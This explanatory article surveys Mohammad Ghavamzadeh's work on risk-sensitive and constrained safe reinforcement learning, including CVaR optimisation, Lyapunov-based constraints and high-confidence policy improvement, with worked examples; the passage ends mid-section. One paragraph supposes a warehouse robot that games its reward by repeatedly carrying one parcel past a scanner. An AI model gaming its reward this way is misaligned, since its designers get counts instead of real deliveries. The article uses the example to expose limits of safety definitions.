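# Mohammad Ghavamzadeh's research on risk-sensitive and constrained safe reinforcement learning

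## Who Ghavamzadeh is and what "safe" means in his work

Mohammad Ghavamzadeh is a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Since at least 2014, he and his co-authors have published on "safe" reinforcement learning, in which the program must seek a high average reward while keeping the risk of bad outcomes within stated bounds. His co-author Yinlam Chow is the first author of the main papers on safety constraints and of much of the work on risk, and Philip Thomas, another co-author, led the work on statistical guarantees. The papers define "safe" in different ways, so a system can be safe under one definition and unsafe under another.

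According to his homepage, Ghavamzadeh received his Ph.D. from the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2005, spent three years as a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Alberta, and in 2008 joined INRIA, France's national research institute for computing, in Lille. He moved to industry in 2013, working first at Adobe Research, then at DeepMind (from 2017), Facebook AI Research (2018) and Google Research (2020). In 2023 he went to Amazon AGI, where his title is senior principal scientist. The homepage still listed Amazon as his employer in December 2025, but whether he holds the post in late 2026 is unconfirmed. At Amazon he was science tech lead for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on the Nova models, which the company released in December 2024. RLHF trains a model on people's judgements of which outputs are better. He also reports that Apple used Mirror Descent Policy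 Optimization, an algorithm he published with Manan Tomar, Lior Shani and Yonathan Efroni, as the main RLHF algorithm for its language models.

### A delivery robot as a Markov decision process

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a warehouse to a loading door, and the floor is divided into squares. The robot's state is the square it stands on, and its actions are moves north, south, east and west. The wheels sometimes slip, so a move north succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise carries the robot sideways. The robot receives a reward of −1 for every move that ends short of the door and 20 for the move that reaches it. These states, actions, probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

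A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, for instance "beside the shelves, go north with probability 0.8 and east with probability 0.2". One complete run to the door, with all its states, actions and rewards, is a trajectory. The return of a trajectory is its total reward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

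With γ = 0.9, a run that reaches the door on its fourth move has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 14.58 = 11.87. Because the wheels slip, one policy produces many trajectories. The goal in ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all its trajectories.

If there are obstacles on the floor, the designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision, but this lets the robot trade damage for speed at a fixed rate. With a penalty of five points, and ignoring discounting, the robot gets a higher return by hitting a shelf whenever that saves it six moves. A constrained MDP (CMDP) instead tracks collisions as a separate cost, say 1 for each contact with an obstacle, and requires the expected total of that cost to stay below a limit d₀. The robot then looks for the policy with the highest expected return among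 those that meet the limit.

Chow uses a very similar example in *Safety in Sequential Decision Making*, a set of slides from about the end of 2018 that credits Ghavamzadeh for general collaboration. An agent crosses a grid to a goal worth 1000, loses 1 in fuel for each step, and incurs a separate cost of 1 whenever it touches lava, with a tolerance of five touches. Chow also shows that the same kind of constraint can limit either the time an agent spends in a dangerous region or the chance that it enters the region at all. To limit the chance of entry, the designer assigns a cost of 1 to the first entry and nothing afterwards, so the undiscounted expected cost equals the probability of entry.

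### Three definitions and where they disagree

In the work on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a policy is safe if its average loss over a chosen fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 5%, stays under a limit. In the work that uses Lyapunov functions, a learner is safe if every policy it follows, during and after training, keeps the expected constraint cost under a limit. In the work on high-confidence policy improvement, a method is safe if it has at most a small chosen probability δ of replacing the policy already in use (the baseline) with a worse one.

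Suppose the warehouse adopts all three. It allows an average of 0.1 contacts per run across all runs and three per run in the worst 1%, and it sets δ at 5%. The following figures are invented for illustration.

| Candidate policy | Average contacts per run (limit 0.1) | Average contacts in the worst 1% of runs (limit 3) | Do the logs show, at 95% confidence, a return no lower than the baseline's? |
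|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow aisle | 0.08: passes | 8: fails | Yes: passes |
| Along the wall | 0.2: fails | 1: passes | Yes: passes |
| Long detour | 0: passes | 0: passes | No, too few comparable runs: fails |

In the narrow aisle, 99 runs in 100 are clean, but in the other one the robot wedges itself between two shelves and hits them eight times. That averages 0.08 hits per run, which looks harmless. The policy that follows the wall brushes it once in every five runs and never does worse, so it breaks the limit on the average even though its bad runs are mild. The two limits can disagree in this way only if the warehouse sets a looser limit for bad runs than for the average. If both limits were the same number, any policy that met the CVaR limit would also meet the limit on the average, because the average over the worst runs cannot be lower than the average over all runs.

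The statistical guarantee, by contrast, depends on both a policy's return and how much data there is to estimate it. The wall policy passes because its return, which counts only moves and deliveries, is higher than the baseline's. A warehouse that wanted the same assurance about collisions would have to test the collision cost separately. The detour never touches anything, but it fails even if its true return is slightly above the baseline's, because a dozen comparable runs in the logs leave too wide a margin of error. *Lecture 14* (Brunskill, 2020), a Stanford lecture that draws on Thomas's slides, describes how a concentration inequality turns n independent estimates of a policy's value into a lower bound that holds with probability 1 − δ. More runs would tighten the bound, so the detour could pass without any change in how the robot drives.

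The table covers only finished policies, so it leaves out safety during training, the hardest part of the Lyapunov definition. Chow describes two goals for constrained learning. The first is to find the best policy that meets the limit, and the second, "more restrictive" goal is to guarantee safety during training. A robot that hits shelves for two weeks before it learns to take the detour meets only the first goal.

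All of this fits within the field's usual definition, which is broad. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the subject as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance and/or respect safety constraints during learning and/or deployment. Ghavamzadeh's co-author Petrik (2023), in *Safe RL*, describes it more narrowly as learning policies that reduce the variability of returns caused by randomness in the environment or uncertainty about the model.

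Chow's slides divide the joint work much as the definitions above do, into safety with respect to a baseline, safety with respect to environment constraints, and robust and risk-sensitive learning. Ghavamzadeh may have divided it differently. In July 2018 he was an invited speaker at a workshop in Stockholm on causal inference and autonomous action, with a talk titled "Three Approaches to Safety in Sequential Decision-making". Thomas was one of the workshop's organisers, and *CausalML 2018* (2018) is its call for papers. All three approaches probably concerned safety with respect to a baseline, though they could instead have been CVaR, constraints and statistical guarantees.

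The evidence for that guess is an undated seminar abstract on UC San Diego's website. It doesn't name the speaker, but the first half fits Ghavamzadeh's papers on safety, and the second half, on controlling systems from raw images, fits another paper he published in 2018. The speaker calls a policy safe if it is guaranteed to perform at least as well as a baseline, and approaches this from three angles. One is off-policy evaluation, which uses data generated by other policies to estimate how well a policy would do. Another is robust control, for policies trained in a simulator that does not quite match the real world. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow published on that problem in 2016.

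The remaining angle is conservative exploration, where the robot learns on the job and the warehouse limits how much performance it may lose while learning. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, study this for bandits, which are decision problems with no changing state. In the standard form of the condition, the learner's expected total must never fall below a fraction 1 − α of what the current policy would have earned. They compare the mean revenues of the two and require the condition to hold at every moment. If the current policy makes 100 deliveries a day and α is 0.1, the learning robot's expected total must be at least 900 deliveries after ten days and 9,000 after a hundred. It can try bolder experiments once it has built up a surplus.

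The motive in the seminar abstract is commercial. A guarantee reduces the risk of deploying a new policy and helps convince product, hospital or investment managers that it "is not going to harm their business".

### Safe exploration and alignment

In the AI safety literature, the problem of avoiding harm while learning is called safe exploration. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues made it one of five research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Their example is a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. A learner finds out which actions are bad largely by taking them, and simple exploration methods pick actions at random or favour unfamiliar ones, whatever the damage. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) cites Amodei and colleagues and gives the example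 of a walking robot, for which a fall can be as damaging in training as in use. According to that paper, most methods either set up a CMDP or restrict the robot's actions with tools from control theory.

Chow, Ofir Nachum, Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán and Ghavamzadeh use CMDPs in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which cites *Concrete Problems* and aims to guarantee safety during training through a set of local linear constraints. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) motivated their experiments. For that paper, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built a set of small grid environments covering eight safety problems. In the safe exploration environment, an agent on an island must reach a goal without stepping into the water, even in its first attempts. The agent receives a reading of its distance from the water.

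Chow's lava grid is similar, but it allows five touches of lava, while a single step into the water on the island is a failure. A limit on expected cost suits harm that people can tolerate in small amounts, such as scraped paint or excess fuel. For irreversible harm, the limit would have to be close to zero, and a learner that starts out ignorant of its surroundings would have hardly any room to explore.

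Alignment is a separate problem, namely whether a system pursues the goals its designers intended. ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, the page for a 2019 workshop at the machine learning conference, distinguishes specification, which is defining the system's purpose, from robustness, which is designing it to withstand perturbations. The Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) places safe exploration under robustness, and reward hacking and preference learning under specification. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), still lists alignment with human preferences and societal norms as a separate concern.

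All three definitions take the reward and the constraint cost as the designer wrote them, and none of the methods built on them checks whether the designer wrote the right thing. Suppose the warehouse robot's reward comes from a scanner at the door that counts parcels, and the robot learns to carry one parcel back and forth past the scanner all day. It touches no shelf during or after training, its worst runs are as good as its best, and one can prove from the logs that its return exceeds the baseline's. The robot is therefore safe under all three definitions, even though it has delivered only one parcel.

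Ghavamzadeh has also worked on the specification side, in a separate part of his research. RLHF is a form of preference learning because it replaces a hand-written reward with one based on people's judgements. His page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023), with Kimin Lee as first author, and two 2025 papers on preference optimisation with Ghavamzadeh as last author. He has also continued to work on the older subject, and his paper on conservative bandits with Rohan Deb and Arindam Banerjee appeared at ICLR in 2025.

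### His public record on AI risk

His public talks on safety have been technical. In 2017 he and Marek Petrik gave a tutorial on risk-averse decision-making at the AAAI conference. In 2018 he taught at a summer school for graduate students in Toronto, and VideoLectures' *Deep Learning and Reinforcement Learning Summer School, Toronto 2018* (2018) includes his one-hour lecture, "Safety in RL". According to his *Teaching Experience*, he lectured at Stanford that autumn on safe and risk-sensitive decision-making. In 2020 he spoke about conservative exploration at an ICML workshop on deploying machine learning systems.

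He also co-chaired a 2019 workshop called "Safety and Robustness in Decision-making" at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. One talk there, Niekum's *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, gives an idea of what "safety" covered. In the abstract, Niekum observes that high-confidence methods had succeeded where good models and plentiful data were available, but that robotics usually offers neither. Niekum adds that researchers had done very little work on safely imitating a demonstrator whose reward function is unknown.

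Ghavamzadeh's homepage contains no statement on catastrophic risk from AI or on AI regulation, and no title in his dblp record from 2019 to 2025 is about either subject. Neither source would necessarily list an interview or a signed open letter, so the lack of a statement there is not evidence of what he thinks.

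## Limiting the worst outcomes with conditional value-at-risk

Before he turned to CVaR, Ghavamzadeh measured risk by variance. In 2013 he and Prashanth L.A. published *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, whose methods trade average performance against variability. However, variance treats unusually low costs as risk, as well as unusually high ones. Suppose policy B costs 5 with probability 0.95 and 45 with probability 0.05, while policy C costs 9 with probability 0.95 and earns 31 with probability 0.05. Both have a mean cost of 7 and a variance of 76, but C never costs more than 9.

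*Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (Tamar, Chow and colleagues, 2015) shows how this can mislead a learner. A simulated trader picks one of three assets. The first has a mean return of 1 and a variance of 1. The second has a mean return of 3 and never returns less than 1, but occasional huge gains make its variance infinite. The third has the highest mean return, 4, and a wide spread. When the trader maximised the mean minus the standard deviation, an objective like that of the 2013 paper, it settled on the first asset. When it maximised the mean minus the semideviation, which counts only results below the mean, it chose the second.

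### VaR, CVaR and two policies

Now compare B with policy A, which always costs 10. B is cheaper on average, but one run in twenty costs 45. Value-at-risk (VaR) at confidence level α is the smallest cost that a run stays within with probability at least α:

VaR_α(Z) = min { z : P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α }

At α = 0.9, A has a VaR of 10 and B has a VaR of 5, because 95% of B's runs cost no more than 5. B is therefore safer by VaR, and would still be if its bad run cost 4,500. CVaR instead averages the costs in the tail. In B's worst 10% of runs, half cost 45 and half cost 5, so the CVaR is 25. Over the worst 5%, it is 45. A's CVaR is 10 at every level, so a CVaR limit of 20 over the worst 10% of runs allows A but rules out B.

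A common shortcut defines CVaR as the mean of all costs at or above the VaR. This fails when a lump of probability sits exactly at the VaR, as it does for B, where the shortcut averages every run and gives 7. Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, use a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev that works in both cases:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over v of { v + E[(Z − v)⁺] / (1 − α) }

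Here (Z − v)⁺ is the amount by which the cost exceeds v, or zero if it doesn't. One can think of v as money set aside before the run, with any shortfall charged at 1/(1 − α) times its size, which is ten times for the worst 10%. The table gives the value of the expression in braces for policy B.

| Amount set aside, v | Worst 10% (α = 0.9) | Worst 5% (α = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 140 |
| 5 | 25 | 45 |
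| 25 | 35 | 45 |
| 45 | 45 | 45 |

At α = 0.9, raising v by one unit adds 1 to the expression. Up to v = 5, it also reduces expected charges by 10. Beyond 5, only the bad run still falls short, so another unit reduces them by only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The minimum is therefore at v = 5, the VaR, and its value is the CVaR of 25. At α = 0.95, each unit between 5 and 45 adds 1 and reduces expected charges by 1, which is why the second column is flat over that range. This form suits a learning algorithm because v is just one more number to adjust, and for a fixed policy the expression is convex in v, so it has no false minima.

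### The 2014 algorithm

Chow and Ghavamzadeh minimise the expected total cost D subject to a limit β on its CVaR. The policy has adjustable parameters θ. A Lagrange multiplier λ, a learned price on breaking the limit, turns the problem into a penalised one:

L(θ, v, λ) = E[D] + λ ( v + E[(D − v)⁺] / (1 − α) − β )

With a limit of 20 on the worst 10%, B has a penalised cost of 7 + 5λ and A has 10 − 10λ. B looks cheaper while λ is below 0.2, and A looks cheaper above that. The algorithm lowers L by changing θ and v and raises it by changing λ. Each iteration has four steps:

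1. Run the current policy N times and record the total cost of each trajectory.
2. Raise v if more than a share 1 − α of the trajectories cost at least v, and lower it if fewer do. This moves v towards the VaR.
3. Change θ so that expensive trajectories become less likely. Each one counts as its cost D plus λ(D − v)⁺ / (1 − α). With λ = 0.2 and v = 5, a run that costs 45 counts as 45 + 2 × 40 = 125.
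4. Raise λ if the estimated CVaR is above β and lower it otherwise, though never below zero.

The step sizes shrink during training, at rates that eventually make v change fastest, the policy next and λ slowest. The proof depends on this difference in speed. A VaR estimate is correct only for a particular policy, so v must settle before the policy changes much, and the policy must adjust to one value of λ before λ changes much.

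In practice, the step sizes can take many iterations to separate. In the 2014 experiment, the step sizes at iteration i were 0.01/i^0.55 for v, 0.05/i^0.8 for the policy and 0.1/i for the multiplier λ. The multiplier therefore began with the largest steps, and the intended order held only after iteration 625 of 1,000. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the limit of endless training and so guarantees little about a run of this length.

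### Why the policy must remember what it has spent

An ordinary MDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. With a CVaR limit, the optimal policy also depends on the cost so far. Suppose v is 20 and two trajectories reach the same square, the first with a cost of 2 so far and the second with 18. A shortcut from that square usually costs 1 but sometimes 10. The first trajectory can take it without risk of exceeding 20, since its total would be at most 12. The second could end at 28, and every unit above 20 carries the extra charge, but a policy based only on the square has to treat both trajectories the same way.

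Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott had proved that there is an optimal policy that depends only on the time, the current state and the discounted cost so far. Chow and Ghavamzadeh use this result in their actor-critic algorithms, which learn an estimate of future cost alongside the policy and update after every action instead of after whole trajectories. Chow and Ghavamzadeh add a remaining budget s to the state. The budget starts at v and becomes (s − cost)/γ after each action, and a negative budget at the end incurs the tail charge. With s included in the state, the penalised problem is an ordinary MDP.

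### What convergence promises

Chow and Ghavamzadeh prove that their algorithm converges to a local saddle point of L. There, no small change to the policy or to v lowers L, and no change to the Lagrange multiplier raises it. The final policy therefore meets the CVaR limit and is at least as good as nearby policies that also meet it. The proof assumes that some policy can satisfy the limit.

A very different policy might still have a much lower cost. The theorem also doesn't establish how long convergence takes, and the 2014 paper notes that no rates were known for algorithms that update at several speeds. The theorem covers only the final policy, not the ones tried during training. For the actor-critic versions, the proof also assumes that samples come from a special discounted distribution over states, which simply following the policy does not produce.

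### The experiments

Both papers test the algorithms on a buyer who must decide when to accept a fluctuating price. In the 2014 version, the price starts at 1, and at each step it either rises by 50%, with probability 0.65, or falls by 20%. Waiting costs 0.1, and the buyer must purchase by step 20. The learner used 100 trajectories per iteration, and the results are averages over 1,000 test runs.

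The longer paper, *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015), appeared in its final version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2018. It lets the designer limit a separate constraint cost, and it adds chance constraints, which cap the probability that the cost exceeds a threshold. In its version of the purchase problem, prices double or halve. The learner uses 500,000 trajectories, and the results are averages over 10,000 test runs.

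| Version and method | Mean cost | CVaR | CVaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 (worst 10%), policy gradient | 0.878 | 2.086 | none |
| 2014, policy gradient with CVaR limit | 1.113 | 1.762 | 1.9 |
| 2014, actor-critic | 1.196 | 2.648 | none |
| 2014, actor-critic with CVaR limit | 1.203 | 2.387 | 2.5 |
| Longer paper (worst 5%), policy gradient | 1.177 | 4.464 | none |
| Longer paper, policy gradient with CVaR limit | 1.997 | 2.000 | 3 |
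| Longer paper, actor-critic | 1.113 | 3.331 | none |
| Longer paper, actor-critic with CVaR limit | 1.326 | 2.145 | 3 |
| Longer paper, actor-critic with chance constraint | 1.817 | 4.006 | none |

Every CVaR-limited policy met its limit and had a lower CVaR than its unconstrained counterpart. The increase in mean cost varied widely. In 2014 the actor-critic cut its CVaR by 10% while raising its mean cost by less than 1%, but in the longer paper the policy-gradient buyer paid 70% more on average. Compared with no constraint, the chance constraint lowered the VaR from 3.22 to 2.30 but raised the CVaR from 3.331 to 4.006, which is the weakness of VaR that policy B illustrates.

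The policy-gradient buyer in the longer paper also stayed further below the limit than it needed to, with a CVaR of 2 when the limit was 3. Chow and colleagues attribute this to local optimality and note that mixing a risk-neutral policy with a cautious one could bring the CVaR up to the limit. With A and B and a limit of 20, choosing B in four runs out of seven gives a CVaR of exactly 20 and a mean cost of 8.29, compared with 10 for A alone.

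Local optima seem to have mattered even more in the 2014 experiment. A buyer who accepted the opening price would pay exactly 1 every time, which is better than all of the experiment's risk-averse policies on both mean and CVaR. The problem is also a poor test of memory because every wait costs the same, so the time step alone is enough to determine what the buyer has spent.

The longer paper's other experiment uses an Adobe simulator built on data from a Fortune 50 company's website. At each of 15 steps, the system shows a visitor one of four types of ad and earns a reward of 1 for a click. Adding the CVaR limit lowered the policy-gradient method's mean return from 0.396 to 0.287 discounted clicks per visitor and raised its reported CVaR from 0.037 to 0.126. For the actor-critic method, the mean fell from 0.581 to 0.253 and the reported CVaR rose from 0 to 0.137.

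Chow and colleagues present this as a guarantee on worst-case revenue, but the CVaR figures can hardly describe the worst 5% of visitors. The mean is 0.287, so most visitors never click, and the worst 5% must average zero. The figures fit an average over the lowest 95%. If that is what they measure, the limit spread clicks across more visitors but lost some of the heavy clickers. That may be good business, but it doesn't protect against rare disasters.

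### From CVaR to all coherent risk measures

CVaR belongs to a family that finance theorists call coherent risk measures. For costs, a coherent measure has four properties:

- **Convexity:** diversifying never increases risk.
- **Monotonicity:** a policy that costs more in every scenario is riskier.
- **Translation invariance:** adding a fixed cost raises the risk by that amount.
- **Positive homogeneity:** doubling every cost doubles the risk.

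VaR is not convex, so diversifying can increase it. B has a VaR of 5 at α = 0.95, but if a firm splits its work evenly between two independent copies of B, the chance that at least one goes wrong is almost 10%, and the VaR rises to 25. With the same split, CVaR over the worst 5% falls from 45 to 26. The mean-standard-deviation rule is not monotonic, which is why the simulated trader rejected an asset that was better at every level of return.

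Tamar and colleagues extend policy gradients to the whole family of coherent risk measures. They use a theorem that every coherent measure equals the expected cost under the worst reweighting of the probabilities within some permitted set. For CVaR over the worst 10%, the reweighting may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to ten, provided that the total stays at one. For B, the worst reweighting raises the chance of the bad run from 5% to 50%, which again gives a CVaR of 25. The algorithm samples outcomes, finds the worst permitted weights by convex optimisation and uses them to estimate the gradient. Like the 2014 algorithm, it seeks only a local optimum. Because the weights stand for errors in the assumed probabilities, a coherent measure also gives some protection against a wrong model.

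### Too few bad runs, and blindness to good ones

A method that optimizes for the worst 1% of runs learns little from the other 99%. With 400 runs per update, only four fall in that 1%. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues identify a second problem, which they call "blindness to success". A method that learns only from its worst runs may never learn from a good strategy, even one it often tries.

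They demonstrate this in a maze with a short path and a long one. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step loses 1, up to 32. The short path has a 20% chance of a guard, who takes away a random number of points, averaging 32. The short path has the better mean return, but the long path has the better CVaR. A standard CVaR policy gradient took the long path in up to half of its training runs, but none of those were among the worst 5%, so they were left out of the gradient. In most updates, all the worst runs had wandered about and scored −32. The gradient depends on differences in return among those worst runs, so it was zero.

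Greenberg and colleagues prove that training for longer rarely helps. If the lowest 25% of returns are identical, the target is the worst 5% and each update uses 400 runs, the chance that training gets unstuck within a million updates is below one in ten million. The theorem covers methods that optimise CVaR alone. The 2014 algorithm also minimises the mean cost, so good runs still influence its policy, but it too learns about the tail from only a few trajectories.

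Their remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. The learner starts by using all its runs and gradually narrows to the worst ones over the first 80% of training. A sampler learns which conditions cause bad results, such as a guard who charges a lot, and generates them more often. Importance weights correct for this oversampling. In the maze, the learner found the long path only when both parts were used. Without the gradual narrowing it kept overlooking successful runs, and without the sampler it took the short path.

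In a driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic car that occasionally braked hard. CeSoR reduced the CVaR of the cost, measured over the worst 1% of outcomes, by 28% relative to the comparison methods and avoided the rare accidents that the risk-neutral driver had. In a server-allocation task, CeSoR kept five servers running and added more at peaks, while the standard CVaR method kept eight running all the time.

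The designers must have at least partial control over the training conditions and must choose which ones to vary. This is easy in a simulator, but seeking out the most dangerous conditions on a real road would risk causing the outcomes the method is meant to limit.

### A dynamic-programming route that fails

Dynamic programming solves an ordinary MDP by working backwards, computing the best value of each state from the values of the states that can follow. CVaR cannot be split into stages in the same way, because the worst 10% of whole trajectories are not made up of the worst 10% of each stage. The 2014 paper handles this by tracking the cost so far. Another 2015 paper, by Chow, Aviv Tamar, Shie Mannor and Marco Pavone, instead tracks a changing risk level. That level is easy to divide into a grid because it always lies between 0 and 1, and many researchers adopted the method believing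 that a fine enough grid would give the optimal policy.

In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, Hau, Delage, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2023) prove that the method can miss the optimal value and policy no matter how fine the grid is. In the true problem, the policy is chosen before the adversary reweights the states. The error arises because the dynamic program reverses this order, which lets the policy's actions depend on the weights.

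An invented example shows the difference. A machine starts in one of two states with equal probability. The quiet state has a cost of 1. In the busy state, the operator either accepts a certain cost of 2 or takes a gamble that costs 5 with probability 0.25 and nothing otherwise. Both choices have a CVaR of 2 over the worst half of outcomes, as does any mixture of them. The dynamic program gives 1.625, which no real policy achieves, because it lets the operator gamble against some weights and play safe against others.

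The error is dangerous for a designer because the computed risk can be lower than the risk of any available policy. Hau and colleagues find the faulty step in several later papers, including work on motion planning for automated vehicles. The method remains correct for evaluating a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues also say explicitly that the error does not affect the 2014 policy-gradient algorithm, because it tracks accumulated cost and never makes the swap.

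They also prove that a decomposition by risk level does work for VaR. Ghavamzadeh and his co-authors built on this in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (AISTATS 2025), which presents a method for optimising VaR from experience, without known transition probabilities, and proves that it converges. This guarantee is stronger than one of reaching a local optimum, but it applies to VaR, which ignores how bad the outcomes in the tail are.

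### Language models

Other researchers have since applied CVaR to language models, where a rare toxic reply can matter more than a slightly better average. Sapana Chaudhary and colleagues, in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), optimise CVaR during RLHF and report fewer toxic outputs on tests of sentiment and toxicity. *RiskPO* (2025) uses a related objective that gives extra weight to low rewards, so that a model learns more from problems it usually gets wrong. Both methods use measured reward to find the tail, so they can miss a harmful answer that scores well, a weakness they share with the warehouse robot's parcel scanner.

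## Keeping expected harm under a limit during training

The convergence proof for the 2014 CVaR algorithm covers only the final policy, so it does not guarantee that earlier policies stay under the limit. This gap comes from the use of a Lagrange multiplier, and it also arises in a constrained MDP with a simpler limit on expected cost. Suppose the warehouse allows an average of 5 contacts per run. A route around the shelves takes 60 moves with 2 contacts, and a route between them takes 40 moves with 12. A Lagrangian learner minimises moves plus λ times contacts, which gives scores of 60 + 2λ and 40 + 12λ, so the shorter route has the lower score until λ reaches 2, even though it exceeds the limit.

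If λ starts at zero and rises by 0.01 for each contact over the limit, it takes 29 updates to pass 2, and the robot averages 12 contacts per run until then. The robot then switches to the long route, but its 2 contacts are under the limit, so λ falls and the robot soon returns to the short route. The best policy takes the short route three times in ten, for an average of 5 contacts and 54 moves, but no value of λ makes that mixture score better than both pure routes.

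Real learners change their policies more gradually, but they too can break the limit while λ adjusts. In the 2018 Lyapunov paper, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues add that searching for a saddle point can be numerically unstable and that λ has no obvious starting value. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still warns that Lagrangian methods do not guarantee zero violations during learning.

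### Spreading the unused budget

Chow, Nachum, Duéñez-Guzmán and Ghavamzadeh start instead from a baseline policy that already meets the limit. They borrow the Lyapunov function from control theory, where engineers use it to show that a system loses energy and settles down. Here it is an upper bound on the constraint cost still to come from each state x:

L(x) = D(x) + ε · T(x)

D(x) is the expected number of contacts from x onwards under the baseline, T(x) is the expected number of steps left, and ε is an extra allowance for each step. If the limit is 5 contacts and the baseline averages 2 over 60 steps, the baseline is 3 below the limit, so ε = 3/60 = 0.05. At the start of a run, L is therefore 2 + 60 × 0.05 = 5, which equals the limit.

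A new policy must satisfy the Lyapunov condition at every state:

(constraint cost at x) + (expected L at the next state) ≤ L(x)

The baseline satisfies this condition with 0.05 to spare at every state, and a new policy may use up that slack. Checking each state separately is enough to limit the total cost of a run. The expected cost of the first step plus L at the second state is at most 5. L at the second state is at least the expected cost there plus L at the third, and so on until the run ends, where L is zero. The expected total cost is therefore at most 5, even if the new policy takes more steps than the baseline.

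Suppose the baseline always goes around a certain shelf, and squeezing through a gap instead would save ten moves but add one expected contact. The left-hand side of the condition is 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 higher for the gap than for the detour, because the gap adds one contact but removes the allowance of 0.05 for each of the ten moves saved. If the robot takes the gap with probability p, the condition requires 0.5p ≤ 0.05, so p can be at most 0.1.

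The new policy then becomes the baseline, and the algorithm recalculates the budget. If every run passes the gap once and nothing else changes, the robot now averages 2.1 contacts and 59 moves. Its allowance is 2.9/59, or about 0.049, and the next update can raise p to just under 0.2.

The learning algorithms spread the allowance evenly across states, although the paper's general formula lets it vary between them. Maximising the sum of the allowances would put the whole budget on the state that the baseline visits least.

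### What the proofs cover

Safe policy iteration is the version for known transition probabilities. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues prove that if the current policy meets the limit, each update produces a policy that also meets it and has no higher expected cost on the main task. The sequence of policies also converges if the algorithm is changed slightly so that each optimisation step has a unique solution.

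The final policy may not be the best one within the limit. The optimality theorem requires a baseline sufficiently close to the optimal policy, and the paper acknowledges that this is hard to verify because the optimal policy is unknown.

The condition is also extremely strict. Under the paper's formula, the share of action probability on which the two policies differ at any state can be at most the unused budget divided by 2T²d, where T is the longest possible run and d is the highest constraint cost per step. With a budget of 3, runs of up to 200 steps and a cost of at most 1 per step, that is 0.0000375, or about one move in 27,000. A baseline that close to the optimal policy leaves almost nothing to improve, so the evidence for good performance comes from the experiments.

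### The grid experiments

The test uses a grid of 25 by 25 squares, much like Chow's lava grid, where each visit to an obstacle counts as one unit of harm. Each move has a 5% chance of going astray, and a run lasts at most 200 steps. The results are averages over 20 trials. In the planning experiments, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues gave the algorithms the transition probabilities and a starting policy that minimised contact with obstacles. They varied the share of squares with obstacles from zero to one half.

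| Planning method | Limit on obstacle visits | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Safe policy iteration | Met at every density | Good at every density |
| Safe value iteration | Met at every density | Near-optimal with few obstacles, worse with many |
| Lagrangian | Violations as density rose | Near-optimal in most settings |
| Two older conservative methods | Met | Close to the starting policy's |

One of the conservative methods divides the limit by the maximum number of steps in a run. With a limit of 5 and a maximum of 200 steps, the agent can move only where the chance of landing on an obstacle is at most 2.5%, however safe the rest of the route is. The Lyapunov method is less strict because it accounts for the harm expected later in the run.

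Linear programming can find the exact optimum of a small CMDP, but it is slow. On a 60-by-60 grid it took over 9,500 seconds, while safe policy iteration took roughly 1,500 seconds (about 60 iterations of 25 seconds each).

In the learning experiments, the agent had to discover the transitions itself. Neural networks estimated how many obstacle visits and steps remained, and the algorithm built L from those estimates, so estimation errors could break the guarantee. The agent saw either its position or an image of the map, and the limit was 1 or 5. Both learning versions earned good returns, sometimes close to those of unconstrained learners. The Lagrangian learner often earned less and was more likely to exceed the limit during training, even though the team had searched extensively for its multiplier.

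However, these runs started from a random baseline, which may not meet the limit, so the proof did not cover the early part of training. Once the algorithms found a safe policy, every later policy was also safe. Safety from the first step requires starting with a safe policy, as the theory assumes.

### Continuous control and a real robot

The 2018 algorithms choose among a few separate actions, but some problems involve actions that can take any value in a range, such as setting a robot's speed. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to these problems. A later version, *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, appeared in 2020 at CoRL, a conference on robot learning.

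Ghavamzadeh and his colleagues propose two methods. One of them, parameter projection, restricts each change to the policy network. Because there are infinitely many states, it checks the Lyapunov condition only on average over sampled states, so some states can violate the condition if others satisfy it with room to spare. When the allowance is the same in every state, this gives the same constraint as Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a 2017 method by Joshua Achiam and colleagues. CPO also shortens any step that fails a final check.

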